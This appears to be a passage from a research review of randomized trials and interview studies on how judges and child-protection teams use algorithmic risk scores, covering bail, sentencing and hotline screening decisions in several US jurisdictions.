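Both trials gave judges a score in only about half of cases. Raji and Liu (2025) argue in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that seeing the score in only some cases could change how judges respond, so a trial's results might differ from what would happen if judges always saw it.

People like to make decisions consistently. A judge who often has to decide without a score might stick to the old routine and ignore the printout when it arrives. Raji and Liu represent this with a simple model:

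*J* = *b* + *f*(share of earlier cases with a score)

*J* is the chance that a judge follows a recommendation they disagree with. *b* is the judge's starting willingness to do so, and *f* rises as the judge sees scores more often.

In an extreme example, a judge disagrees with 30 of every 100 recommendations and follows them only if scores appear in more than 60% of cases. A trial that showed the score in half of cases would find no effect, but showing it in every case would change 30 of every 100 decisions.

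A trial could also exaggerate the effect. Judges may stop responding if the score marks too many people as high risk, because they can jail or supervise only so many. They may also lose trust after seeing the score make mistakes. A trial that shows judges only half the scores gives them fewer reasons to ignore those scores, so their response might weaken once the court shows them all.

A judge who notices that past missed court dates lead to high scores might also become stricter with similar defendants in cases where no score is provided. Decisions in the two groups would then look more alike, and the trial would underestimate the effect of providing scores.

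Imai and colleagues looked for this kind of spillover in the Dane County data by testing whether decisions on one hearing day depended on how many cases had come with a PSA on the previous hearing day. They found no sign of it, but the test would reliably detect only a large effect, one that multiplied the odds of a harsher decision by about 2.7. The test also couldn't show how a judge would behave after months of seeing the PSA in every case, because that never happened during the trial.

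A better design would vary how often judges see scores, for example by showing them to some judges in a quarter of cases and to others in three quarters, so researchers could compare their responses. This would take many judges, but Raji and Liu describe the Dane County data as coming from only one. Randomizing by defendant, as in Utah, doesn't solve the problem, because the same judge can still see cases with and without scores.

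Raji and Liu's argument is a reason for caution about the small effects in Dane County, but it isn't evidence that the effects would have been larger. They used data from the trial to simulate judges who behave as their models assume, which can't establish that real judges behave that way. Dane County's switch to printing the PSA for everyone in 2020 isn't a clean test of the argument either, because the pandemic disrupted courts soon afterwards.

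### Sentencing hypothetical defendants

Even when the score is randomized, rich and poor defendants can differ in other ways. If a judge responds differently to the same score for a poorer defendant, the reason could be poverty or something else about the case. Researchers can remove the other differences by using invented cases that are identical except for the defendant's wealth.

In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants* (2020), Skeem, Scurich and Monahan asked judges to sentence a hypothetical defendant with or without risk assessment information. The defendant was relatively poor in some versions and better off in others. The information made judges more likely to incarcerate the poorer defendant and less likely to incarcerate the richer one. A risk score can therefore widen the sentencing gap between rich and poor defendants even if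 both have the same score, because judges may interpret it differently.

The experiment is stronger evidence about how judges can interpret a score than about what they do in court. The sentences were hypothetical, so no defendant went to jail and no judge risked being blamed in a newspaper for a defendant's next crime. If fear of blame affects real decisions, as Albright suggests for Kentucky, a written exercise will mostly fail to capture it. The exercise also left out lawyers, who might explain why a defendant lost a job, and the crowded court calendar.

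A made-up defendant also can't reoffend, so the experiment can't show whether the score led to better or worse decisions. And a judge who considers one invented case has no time to get used to the score or lose interest in it, as judges in Kentucky and Virginia seem to have done.

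## Randomized trials of risk scores in child protection

In the court trials, showing judges a score changed some bail decisions but had no detectable effect on new crimes or missed court dates. Researchers have run three comparable trials in child protection, and two of them report benefits for children. The trials tested scores at different points in the process:

| Place | Who decided | Decision | What chance determined |
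|---|---|---|---|
| A large Colorado county | Teams of about six workers | Whether to investigate a referral | Whether teams could see scores for a household |
| Douglas County, Colorado | Teams of workers | Whether to investigate a referral | Whether a team could see scores at its meeting |
| Northampton County, Pennsylvania | Supervisors | Which cases under investigation needed closer scrutiny | Whether the supervisor received a score |

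### The same number of investigations

In *Better Together?*, the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills report on 4,681 children referred to an unnamed Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Each weekday morning, teams led by a supervisor reviewed new referrals and had to decide unanimously what to do. Someone read out the caller's account, and then a team member looked up the family's score, if one was available.

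Vaithianathan and her colleagues built the tool. Like the AFST, it scores each child from 1 to 20 for the chance of removal from home within two years. That chance was 14% at a score of 15 and 48% at a score of 20. The model used the family's history but not the current allegation, and the county attached no recommendation to the score. Teams wrote down the score for at least 73% of the children who had one available.

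The trial randomly assigned whole households to have scores available or not, and a family that was referred again stayed in its original group. The trial therefore compares families whose scores were always available with families whose scores never were.

Teams investigated about 30% of children in both groups, and the tool didn't shift investigations towards children with high scores. With or without it, a child who scored 20 was hardly more likely to be investigated than one who scored 1. Grimon and Mills give several reasons why this could happen even if the score was informative. State law requires an investigation for some allegations and rules it out for others, whatever the family's history. Many high-scoring children already had open cases, and 30% of children with the top score had been investigated in the previous year.

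An earlier draft reported that teams with the tool seemed to investigate fewer high-scoring families and more low-scoring ones, although the evidence was weak (*p* = 0.098). Grimon and Mills later traced the result to 544 children whose referrals went to overflow teams. Discussion notes confirmed that those teams hadn't used the tool, so it couldn't have caused any difference between the two groups there. The researchers now exclude these children, and the pattern has disappeared. The exclusion makes sense, but they made it after seeing the puzzling result, which is a reason to treat the other estimates with some caution too.

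### Fewer injuries, according to hospital records

To find out whether children were safer, the researchers matched them to hospital records from across the state. They counted six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment, starting 30 days after the referral, and combined them into a harm index. For each kind of visit *k*, they calculated how far a child's count *x* was from the average in the group without scores, in standard deviations:

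*z*ₖ = (*x*ₖ − meanₖ) ÷ SDₖ

The index is the average of the six *z* values, so a rare kind of visit counts as much as a common one. It is rescaled to have a standard deviation of one in the group without scores.

| Visits per 100 children | Without scores | Change with scores | Relative change | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admissions | 54.3 | −6.9 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injuries | 16.6 | −3.4 | −21% | 0.068 |
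| Avoidable emergency visits | 13.7 | −1.6 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 7.9 | −3.4 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 1.2 | −0.2 | −16% | 0.585 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −0.5 | −34% | 0.142 |

Every individual estimate is a decrease, but none is statistically significant at the 5% level. The index fell by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046), and the confidence interval for the decrease is from almost zero to about 0.1. For scale, children who entered foster care during the trial scored 0.46 higher on the index than those who did not.

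The paper's abstract reports a 29% reduction in injuries, but the estimate for the whole sample is 21%. The larger figure appears to come from children referred in the first year, whom the researchers could follow for longer. They hadn't planned to analyse those children separately. They had registered the six outcomes before the trial, but not a method for combining them. Other methods give similar results, with *p* values from 0.045 to 0.100.

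Much of the improvement may come from very few children. About 1.5% of children without scores (roughly 31 of 2,098) were in the worst 1% of the whole sample, compared with about 0.6% of children with scores (roughly 16 of 2,583). These children's index values ranged from 2.6 to 29 standard deviations above the average. If they averaged about six standard deviations above it, having fewer of them in the group with scores would account for the entire improvement in the index. The result is no less important for that, because a hotline exists to prevent harm to the worst-off children. But a few children with many hospital visits could have ended up in one group by luck. Adjusting for earlier hospital visits barely changes the estimate, which makes luck less likely.

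Software errors cause a smaller problem. The organisation running the tool accidentally overwrote some families' assignments, so the researchers dropped 238 children. The attempted repair then gave scores to 80 children who had started without them. Under the least favourable assumption about those 80, the improvement in the index is 0.041 and no longer statistically significant.

The improvement was similar for children referred in the first three quarters of the trial and absent for those referred in the last quarter. The effect may have faded, as it did in Travis County's courts. But the hospital data stopped in June 2022, three months after the trial ended, which left little time for a difference to appear among the children referred last.

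### How a score can redirect attention

Grimon and Mills argue that the tool helped, even though teams didn't investigate more families or more high-scoring ones, because it directed their attention to information the score left out. Since the score summarized a family's history, teams could spend less effort piecing that history together and more on what the caller had reported. They could then choose better among families with the same score.

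Suppose each group has 100 children, ten of them in serious danger, and teams investigate 30 in each group. Teams without scores reach four of the ten, and teams with scores reach six. The number of investigations is the same, and the six might have no higher scores than the four, but the teams with scores screen out four children in serious danger instead of six.

In the trial, among children whom teams screened out on the first call, the harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower when teams had the scores, although this difference narrowly missed significance at the 5% level. Nobody had investigated these families after that call, so the difference probably comes from which children the teams screened out. Among children whom teams screened in, investigators found injuries in about 11% when teams had the scores and 6% when they didn't. Investigators weren't shown the scores, so they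 had no obvious reason to examine one group more closely.

These estimates can be right only if investigations were very effective. The groups with and without scores began with the same average danger, so if the screened-out children were 0.06 standard deviations safer with scores, the screened-in children must have started about 0.14 standard deviations worse off than those screened in without scores. Yet by a rough calculation, they ended up slightly better off, so investigations would have had to remove all of the extra danger. That seems a lot to expect, and the estimates are imprecise enough that the true benefit could be much smaller.

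The researchers also searched the teams' notes to see whether their attention had changed. When teams saw scores, the share of notes that mentioned siblings or custody rose by 4.1 percentage points from 59%, and the share with words about time, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate", rose by 4.3 points from 65%. This is reasonable evidence that the discussions changed a little, but weaker evidence that the change protected anyone. The researchers chose the words with the tool's design in mind, and a team looking at a score based on family history might write "prior" more often without deciding any differently.

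The gains were concentrated in complicated cases. For children with no relevant hospital visit in the previous 180 days, scores made no difference to the index. For the 16% with such a visit, the index fell by about 0.3 standard deviations. Almost all the improvement was also among children whose teams had written "unclear", a question mark or something similar in their notes. One possible explanation is that scores free people to think about hard cases. A simpler one, which Grimon and Mills say they can't rule out, is that looking up any number reminds a team to consider the family's past.

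### If the score had decided alone

Would children have done better still if the county had simply investigated those with the highest scores? The law didn't allow the researchers to test this, so they simulated it using the children without scores. The simulated rule investigates the highest-scoring 30%, which matches the teams' own rate:

| | Rule would investigate | Rule would not investigate |
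|---|---|---|
| Team investigated | Use the child's actual outcome | Assume the child would have been no worse off without a visit |
| Team did not investigate | Assume a visit would have reduced harm by some amount *R* | Use the child's actual outcome |

The assumption in the top right cell favours the rule, because it treats every investigation the rule skips as unnecessary. For realistic values of *R*, teams with scores still did slightly better than the rule, although the difference could easily be due to chance. The simulation can't show whether the rule would beat teams without scores, because its assumptions guarantee that the rule does at least as well as those teams.

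Grimon and Mills also considered a default of investigating the highest scorers, as in Allegheny County. Children who scored 20 and were screened out later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool, compared with about 0.1 with it. A default might therefore have helped teams that couldn't see scores, while teams that could see them were already finding most of the endangered children in that group. The comparison covers few children, and its *p* value is 0.070.

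### Race in the Colorado trial

Without scores, teams were about 20 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children. The tool narrowed that gap by an estimated 13 points, but only 170 of the children were Black, and the margin of error includes zero.

The gap between Black children and others narrowed almost entirely among those with below-median scores. In that half, teams without scores investigated about 69% of Black children and 27% of others, while teams with scores investigated about 32% and 30%. Grimon and Mills suggest that a low score made workers question a stereotype. But the result depends on how they define race and group the scores. In the analysis they registered before the trial, which uses the full 1-to-20 scale instead of two halves, the change isn't statistically significant. In Allegheny County, Rittenhouse and colleagues found the clearest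 narrowing at the high end of the scale, where investigation was the default.

The tool may also have reduced differences in harm between groups. The estimated gap in the index between Black children and others shrank by 62%, and the gap between children whose families received food assistance and those whose families didn't shrank by 55%. These changes aren't statistically significant either. Earlier versions of the paper reported strong evidence for them from a test of all the groups together, but the statistical command used for that test gave the wrong result.

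If the teams had followed the score alone, they would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than they did. As in Allegheny County, people using a score produced smaller gaps between groups than a rule based on the score would have.

### Douglas County and the returning families

Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman evaluated a similar tool in Douglas County, Colorado. The tool calculated each child's score from 460 pieces of information. About 35% of children with a score of 20 were removed from their homes within two years, compared with fewer than 5% of those scoring below 9. The county randomly chose which teams could see the scores at their meetings.

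In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) report that access to the scores had an "unexpectedly modest" impact on decisions. They recorded some of the meetings, and in transcripts covering 207 referrals they found only two cases in which workers changed a decision because of a high score.

The design works well for measuring how a score affects the decision at a given meeting, but less well for measuring what later happens to a child, because a family that is referred again could be assigned to the other group. If half of all meetings had scores, the chance that a family had been scored at least once would be 50% after one referral, 75% after two, and 87.5% after three.

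Randomizing families again at each referral makes a lasting benefit harder to detect. Suppose every family is referred twice, and showing the team a score prevents four injuries per 100 families each time. If families keep their original assignment, the scores prevent eight injuries per 100 families in one group and none in the other, a difference of eight. If the trial randomizes families again at the second referral, half of each original group gets a score then. The scores then prevent six injuries per 100 families in the group scored at the first referral and two in the other group, a difference of only four.

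Comparing ever-scored families with never-scored families would be worse. Families with more referrals have more chances to be scored and probably have more serious problems, so the tool could appear to cause harm.

### Northampton County's investigations

The third trial tested a risk score at a later stage than the other two, after staff had chosen which calls to investigate. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) covers 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors received the score with the usual case records when they were deciding which investigations needed closer attention.

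Supervisors with access to scores placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and provided services to more of them. Little changed for lower-risk children. Later referrals for maltreatment fell. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that scores widened racial gaps in decisions or outcomes.

Designers of risk scores usually hope for this response, in which intervention increases at the top of the scale and changes little below it. The larger Colorado trial found no such shift, so its explanation of how scores help may not apply in Northampton County. Supervisors there may simply have treated a high score as a reason to act.

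### Why the trials differ

One likely reason is the stage of the decision. A hotline team mainly decides whether to visit a family, and the law often determines that choice. A supervisor overseeing an investigation has more ways to respond to a high score, such as arranging services or seeking a placement. A prediction of long-term risk may also be more relevant at that stage, because the supervisor is deciding how much help the family needs.

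Teams make the decisions at the Colorado hotlines, so a score has to influence the whole group, and one unconvinced member could hold out. A single supervisor may find it easier to act on a score, but a group might interpret it more sensibly. In the larger Colorado trial, the benefits looked somewhat greater in bigger teams, but the difference could be due to chance. Both Colorado trials involved teams, so group decisions can't explain why one reported safer children and the other reported little effect.

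The trials' results might differ because of the outcomes measured. In the larger trial, teams investigated the same share of children and didn't favour high scores, so it would also look like a failure if judged only by screening decisions. The apparent benefit showed up in hospital records. The scores in Douglas County could likewise have helped workers choose better which families to investigate without noticeably changing the investigation rate. The modest effect on decisions suggests that workers didn't follow the scores closely, but it doesn't show that the scores were useless.

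The trials also differed in statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. Even with 4,681 children, the larger Colorado trial had only about a 20% chance of detecting a 15% change in removals, because few referred children are removed and most children in a hotline trial are never investigated. In Northampton County every family had got further into the system, so a change in placements should have been easier to detect. Randomizing by meeting, as Douglas County did, also reduces power. The recorded meetings covered about five referrals each, and those referrals shared a team and the same access to scores, so they provide less information than five referrals assigned separately would.

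### Do fewer referrals mean less harm?

Northampton County's fall in referrals looks like good news for children, but a referral records what somebody reported. A simple way to write this is:

referrals = incidents of maltreatment × chance that someone reports each one + reports where no maltreatment occurred

Referrals could fall because parents stop hurting their children, or because fewer people see the children or decide to call. They could also rise when a family gets help, since a visiting worker may notice things that nobody else would. The evaluators in Allegheny County could therefore treat either a rise or a fall as a good sign.

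In the larger Colorado trial, 61% of children were referred again without scores, and scores lowered that by 1.8 percentage points, with a margin of error from a fall of about six points to a rise of two. Repeat referrals from the police fell by 12.5%, while those from schools rose by 7.6%. Grimon and Mills consider police reports more reliable and see the difference as a sign that total referrals are a noisy measure of harm. Their interpretation is reasonable, but neither change is statistically significant, so the difference could be entirely due to chance.

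One advantage of hospital records is that child-protection workers don't create them. The records could still be misleading if scores made parents more reluctant to seek medical care, but the share of children with any hospital visit barely changed. The bigger weakness is that most injuries aren't caused by maltreatment. A doctor's diagnosis of maltreatment is the most direct measure, but diagnoses were too rare in the trial to tell whether their rate changed.

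Foster care further complicates the Northampton result, because a child who no longer lives with a parent is less likely to be reported as that parent's victim. Suppose 40 of every 100 high-risk children would be referred again if they all stayed at home, and scores lead supervisors to remove ten more children with the same average risk. If nobody reports those ten while they are away, referrals fall from 40 to 36, even though no home has become safer. The ten children may be better protected, but they have also been separated from their families, which referral counts don't measure. Counting only the children who stayed at home wouldn't solve the problem, because the scores affected which children stayed.

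## How judges explain following or setting aside a score

Court records show how often judges depart from recommendations but contain little about their reasons. In Kentucky, a judge could satisfy the law by saying "flight risk" to an officer. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on artificial intelligence and judges, reports that overrides are common and that researchers are increasingly trying to isolate the reasons for them.

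Some researchers have asked judges directly. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022) and *The Intuitive-Override Model* (DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues, 2021) examine judges who already used the PSA. Esthappan interviewed bail judges in four courts, each with a different tool. Two other studies cover sentencing. *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) reports a survey of judges in Virginia, and *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) draws on interviews with judges and other officials in Pennsylvania.

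| Study | Who took part | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Yacoby and colleagues | 8 judges in two states | Judges talked through four or five hypothetical cases each |
| DeMichele and colleagues | Judges in three cities that adopted the PSA early; number not reported | Interviews of 45 to 90 minutes |
| Esthappan | 27 judges in four large urban courts | Interviews averaging 52 minutes, plus 50 hours of observation in one court |
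| Garrett and Monahan | 85 of Virginia's 161 circuit judges | Anonymous postal survey |
| Pruss | 23 judges and other court officials | Interviews |

### What judges look at first

Yacoby and colleagues based their cases on records from an Iowa county. They showed each judge the charge, the defendant's risk factors, the PSA scores and a recommendation, and asked the judge to think aloud. The judges looked first at the violence flag and at whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanor. Several said they cared more about the listed risk factors, such as pending charges and missed court dates, than about the scores.

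The PSA calculates its scores from those factors, so a judge who reads the factors and skips the score is mostly weighing the same facts differently. Judges may also have read the factors quickly. According to the researchers, judges scanned them for anything unusual and then moved on to the recommendation.

Most judges considered the recommendations but did not follow all of them. One accepted them when scores were very high or very low and went back to the individual factors for scores in the middle. A judge in Esthappan's study also found very high and very low scores the most useful. Judges who use scores this way could follow the tool often without being influenced much by it, because they would probably have agreed with it in the extreme cases anyway.

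Another judge in the think-aloud study followed the PSA's recommendations even when they seemed too demanding for a defendant. Trainers had asked for this so that researchers could evaluate the tool, although its developer says judges are free to depart from it. The fact that judges in that court followed the recommendations would therefore be poor evidence that they trusted the PSA.

### A score as a check on intuition

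DeMichele and colleagues interpret their interviews through an "intuitive-override" model, borrowed from Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich's earlier research on judges. In this model, people usually decide quickly by intuition, and slower, deliberate reasoning can sometimes correct the result. "Override" here means that deliberation overrides a hunch, not that a judge overrides a score.

A risk score could prompt a judge to question a first impression. For example, a judge might feel that a man charged with burglary is dangerous, see a low score, and stop to consider why it differs from that impression. The judge might still set bail, but only after this check. If scores work this way, they should change decisions mainly when they conflict with the judge's first impression.

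DeMichele and colleagues don't test the model, and their interviews give it limited support. The judges who most liked the PSA tended to say it confirmed what they had already decided. They thought it would be more useful to younger or less experienced colleagues.

A score can also replace deliberation. One judge told Esthappan that a high score made him look for the reasons behind it, but that he went straight to the number in the file when he was in a hurry. Bail hearings are often rushed, which makes intuition risky and leaves judges little time to question the score.

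To encourage deliberation and make clear how sensitive the PSA was to each fact, Yacoby and colleagues showed judges how a single change to a defendant's record, such as one fewer missed court date, would alter the recommendation. At first, all eight judges thought the record had actually changed. Once they understood that it hadn't, they ignored the information, and none changed a decision because of it. The researchers gave the second group of four judges more training, but the result was the same. One judge did say that a large swing in the recommendation would raise doubts about the tool.

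### Doubts about accuracy

Judges in both PSA studies distrusted the tool in domestic violence cases. Some of the judges DeMichele and colleagues interviewed also wanted evidence that it worked on local defendants. One judge in Virginia compared using the sentencing score to consulting a psychic.

Some doubts came from misunderstandings. A judge in the think-aloud study objected that a young defendant with no record scored 2 for new crime despite facing only one charge. The judge seems to have read the score as a count of charges, but the defendant's age had probably raised it. Trust in the people who prepare the scores may also matter. Esthappan found more scepticism in the southern court, where judges were largely unfamiliar with the pretrial officers.

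In the Dane County and Utah trials, judges' decisions moved somewhat towards the PSA's recommendations when they could see them, which shouldn't happen if they thought the score was worthless. Judges who distrust the score only in particular kinds of cases, such as domestic violence, should override it more in those cases, but neither PSA interview study counted real overrides by type of case.

Doubt about accuracy also does not explain the behavior of Kentucky judges well. They became more lenient when the state added a recommendation to the score, even though the score was no more accurate than before.

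Whether judges' doubts are justified depends on the tool. Virginia's score ranked offenders only slightly better than chance, so judges there had good reason to be sceptical. Bail judges may be overconfident. Most of those in Angelova's study did worse than the algorithm, yet many judges in a survey cited by Garrett and Monahan believed their own judgement was more accurate than a sentencing tool. That survey was small and unrepresentative, covering 137 judges in 37 states.

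### Facts the score leaves out

A judge can think a score is accurate for the average defendant and still depart from it because of something in the case. The judges DeMichele and colleagues interviewed wanted to know about weapons, injuries, mental illness and what the victim had said. In the court Esthappan observed, a judge interrupted a defence lawyer who was citing a client's low score, and ordered the client detained because the alleged offence involved a high-capacity gun magazine. The same judge had complained in an interview that the tool did not consider weapons.

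If judges override scores because of facts the tool leaves out, overrides should cluster in cases with those facts. A review of more than 1,500 Chicago cases that the *Chicago Sun-Times* reported in 2016 found such clustering. As Garrett and Monahan describe it, judges departed from the risk tool 85% of the time. They required bail for 98% of people charged with gun possession, while the tool recommended it in about 5% of those cases.

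A rate of 98% suggests that judges were applying their own rule about guns more than weighing the details of each case. They may have thought gun possession was more dangerous than the score indicated, or that it deserved a stricter response whatever the risk.

Judges who make good use of facts missing from the score should also make better decisions than they would by following it. *Man and machine* reports that the minority of judges in Angelova's study whose decisions were better than the score's recommendations were less likely than the others to release people with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. That may mean they were better at picking out the relevant facts.

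### Other aims, and a shortage of treatment

Judges sometimes depart from a score for reasons unrelated to predicting risk. One judge told DeMichele and colleagues that people repeatedly charged with public nuisance offences often scored as very high risk because they missed court. She was inclined to release them anyway because she thought jail was counterproductive. Bail judges must protect the public while imposing the least restrictive conditions that will do so, and Esthappan's interviewees said this balance was difficult.

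Judges have more aims to balance at sentencing. Eight in ten of the Virginia judges who answered the survey said sentences for drug and property offences should reflect the risk of reoffending as well as the seriousness of the offence and the offender's blameworthiness. A judge with that view could accept that someone is low risk and still choose prison.

If judges set aside risk scores to pursue aims other than preventing reoffending, their departures should follow a pattern that would persist even with better predictions. Virginia judges' leniency towards young defendants fits this explanation, but it doesn't prove that their aim is lawful. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) lists race, along with age and gender, among the factors that Virginia judges considered besides the risk of reoffending.

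Judges may also set aside a recommendation because they have nowhere suitable to send the person. In the Virginia survey, seven in ten judges rated local alternatives, such as outpatient drug or mental health programmes, as less than adequate. Three quarters said that having more alternatives would change their sentencing. One judge reported a 13-week wait for a first mental health interview.

This explanation has more support than most, because Garrett and Monahan compared it with what judges did. Judges gave more alternative sentences in districts where more treatment was available. Other differences between districts, such as wealth or the kinds of offenders who come before the courts, could account for part of that relationship.

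Many alternative sentences didn't depend on a place in a treatment program, however. Of the 1,433 low-risk offenders who received an alternative sentence in the 2016 financial year, about 86% got supervised probation, 47% went to jail instead of prison, and only 20% got substance abuse treatment (one sentence could include several of these). A lack of treatment places therefore didn't prevent judges from following the recommendation, though they may have been reluctant to put someone with an addiction on probation without treatment.

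### Blame and legitimacy

Esthappan argues that judges use scores to protect their legitimacy, or other people's acceptance of their decisions as proper. In this account, judges face three pressures that often conflict: the court expects them to get through cases quickly, the law calls for both safety and restraint, and the public may punish them for a mistake. Judges cite a score when it eases one of these pressures and play it down when it doesn't.

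As in Albright's model, judges expected blame mainly for releases that went wrong. Several feared seeing in the news that someone they had released had hurt somebody. A score can help protect judges from blame, and one admitted citing a score to justify a decision that a victim opposed.

Esthappan concludes that judges use scores to legitimise punishment. But in the last example, the judge was explaining how he would respond to a victim who wanted the defendant locked up. This suggests that judges could use scores to defend lenient decisions as well as harsh ones, which is closer to Albright's explanation of what happened in Kentucky.

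The evidence is mixed on whether fear of blame is the main reason judges override recommendations. If it is, judges should follow recommendations to detain and override recommendations to release. Kentucky judges did override many recommendations for release without money bail. But judges in Angelova's study often released people the tool recommended detaining, which is the decision a judge worried about blame should most want to avoid. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that the Dane County judge was usually more lenient than the PSA when they disagreed.

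The evidence on elections is no clearer. Albright found that Kentucky judges who had faced an election opponent didn't respond more to the recommendation than judges who hadn't. In Esthappan's study, judges in the southern and western courts stood for re-election, but judges in the other two courts seemed more worried about the political legitimacy of the scores. Local arguments over bail reform had put those judges under closer public scrutiny, so whether judges face election may be a poor measure of how exposed they feel.

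Some judges in Angelova's study became harsher after an unrelated defendant was arrested for a violent crime. They may have feared blame, or the vivid case may have made every defendant seem more dangerous. Fear of blame probably affects some decisions, especially after bad publicity, but it can't explain the many lenient overrides.

### Defending discretion

Judges also object to letting a tool decide for them. The judges DeMichele and colleagues interviewed tended to call the PSA one tool among many, and one said judges were "the definitive answer". In Virginia, Garrett and Monahan asked judges about a rule that would require a written reason for denying a low-risk offender an alternative sentence. Six in ten thought it would lead to more alternative sentences, but two thirds opposed it.

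The written comments that Garrett and Monahan quote are about the workload of explaining decisions, although the judges' opposition looks like a defence of discretion. One judge estimated that each explanation would take three to ten minutes. A judge could sincerely object to the paperwork and also welcome the freedom of not having to explain.

If judges were mainly defending their discretion, they should resist recommendations whatever the score, and similar offenders should get different sentences depending on the judge. Sentences in Virginia did vary widely, with individual judges giving alternative sentences to between 7% and 85% of low-risk offenders. Some of that range could reflect chance, local treatment options or differences between offenders, so it doesn't measure resistance by itself.

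In a lawsuit over the cash-bail system in Harris County, Texas, a federal judge found that judges there also departed from the pretrial services department's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time, according to Garrett and Monahan. In Judge Clement's opinion in *ODonnell v. Harris County* (2018), a federal appeals court agreed that the system violated due process, partly because decisions were arbitrary in practice, but it declined to require written reasons for every denial of release.

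The departure rate doesn't show whether judges were protecting their discretion, avoiding blame or following old routines. If the decisions were as arbitrary as the court found, the departures probably didn't come from careful judgements about individual defendants. The rate also predates a 2019 settlement, under which the county now releases most people arrested for misdemeanors promptly, without a bail hearing, according to the ODonnell Monitor (2026).

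Judges may also ignore a score because nobody has made it part of their work. In Pennsylvania, Pruss found that judges overwhelmingly ignored a new sentencing tool. Pruss points to local customs about pre-sentence reports, changes that the state's sentencing commission made to the tool after years of opposition, and poor communication with judges, and did not think distrust or fear of automation could explain the result. Virginia also gave newly appointed judges little training on its risk score. They saw two slides about it in a 26-slide presentation and received no further training on it.

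### Why a stated reason may not be the cause

People don't always know why they made a decision. DeMichele and colleagues describe a long-standing view among legal scholars that judges decide by intuition and find the legal reasoning afterwards. If that is even partly true, the reasons judges give in interviews may not be what caused their decisions. For example, a judge who felt uneasy about a defendant might sincerely cite a gun charge that wouldn't have mattered if the defendant had made a better impression.

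Some reasons are easier to admit than others. A judge can sound responsible by telling a researcher that a score omits the victim's account, but might be embarrassed to admit racial bias or fear of press coverage. The surveys and interviews relied on volunteers, who may have been more interested in risk scores, or more opposed to them, than other judges. The think-aloud study used hypothetical defendants, so the judges had no lawyers to hear and no public reaction to fear.

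In the hearings Esthappan watched, judges routinely said that a validated risk assessment guided their decisions. When they departed from a score, they often said they were doing so "despite" it and added a brief moral comment about the case. Judges could use these phrases as a respectable way to explain either following or departing from a score, so their statements alone can't show how much the score mattered.

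Judges can also mistake agreeing with a tool for being influenced by it. Esthappan cites a national survey in which 79% of judges said their decisions were always or often consistent with a pretrial tool's recommendations. A judge could truthfully say this even if the tool changed few decisions, as in Dane County, where the judge mostly agreed with the PSA even without seeing it.

Conversely, a judge who claims to ignore the score may still become more cautious after seeing a 6. To find out, researchers would need to compare what each judge says with how that judge's decisions change when a score is available. The Virginia survey can't be used for this comparison because it was anonymous, so researchers can't match a judge's answers to the sentences that judge imposed.

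## How child-welfare staff talk about and interpret a score

Many child-protection agencies decide in teams whose members discuss their views aloud, whereas a judge usually reads a score alone and researchers have to ask about it afterwards. During the randomized trial in Douglas County, Colorado, Eiermann and colleagues had access to recordings of team discussions made soon after the county introduced its tool. The teams paid attention to very high and very low scores, ignored those in the middle, and usually explained away a score that contradicted their own view.

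The county recorded 52 meetings, and 41 of the recordings were usable. Those 41 cover 207 referrals, only some of which went to teams that could see a score.

### When the team sees the number

Teams had a routine for screening referrals long before they had scores. *Sibyl* (2021) describes one Colorado county where teams without a model spent five to ten minutes on a referral, much of it listing the facts that made abuse more or less likely and weighing them against each other.

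Teams in Douglas County followed a similar routine and spent an average of about 12 minutes on a referral. They first read about the family's past contact with child protection and the courts, then read the new report, then discussed both. The county told teams with access to the score to form an initial view before looking it up.

Douglas County's team saw the score after studying much of the family history behind it, and by then was usually leaning towards an answer. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills suggest that scores helped teams in another Colorado county by sparing them some of the work of piecing together a family's history. The score came too late to save Douglas County's team much of that work.

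Staff had three hours of training. Trainers told them the score drew on past child-welfare referrals and public benefits, left out the current report, and didn't require any particular decision. Some workers admitted they hadn't read the training materials or didn't know which records the model used. The screen also showed how often children with each score later entered foster care, but in the recordings staff discussed only the number from 1 to 20.

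### Scores in the middle

When a score matched the team's view, someone would say it made sense and the team would move on. Eiermann and colleagues found no case of anyone questioning such a score.

Scores near the middle frustrated staff. One team couldn't decide whether a complicated referral justified an investigation. They looked up the score, an 8, and felt it didn't help them decide. One worker called a 12 "very neutral", and another described mid-range scores as "useless".

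An 8 was more informative than that team thought. Fewer than 5% of children with scores below 9 entered foster care within two years, so the team could have found the score somewhat reassuring. Staff seem to have read any score near 10 as "don't know". They could have chosen a foster-care rate above which they would lean towards investigating, but the researchers never saw a team do this. But foster-care rates differed only moderately across the middle of the scale, so staff were partly right that a few points there meant little.

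This limits how much a score can help with a hard decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe the AFST as a way to identify high-risk cases when the call is inconclusive. If inconclusive calls often get middling scores, staff get little guidance from the score on the calls where they most need it.

### Explaining a disagreement

Teams sometimes guessed the score before looking. In one exchange, a worker guessed 8 and a colleague thought that was fair, but the score was 15. Someone asked whether the family had a history, and was told it wasn't too bad. The worker who had guessed 8 decided to stick with 8. Nobody in the exchange offered or asked for another explanation of the high score.

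More often, staff did find an explanation. They screened out one referral with a score of 19 because the family's problems were in the past and the agency had already investigated them. They screened out another referral with the same score, for suspected neglect, after a worker noted that the child showed no sign of malnourishment, had soap to wash with, and had eventually got home from school. Another team thought alcohol had inflated a score, although the parents had reportedly been sober for two weeks.

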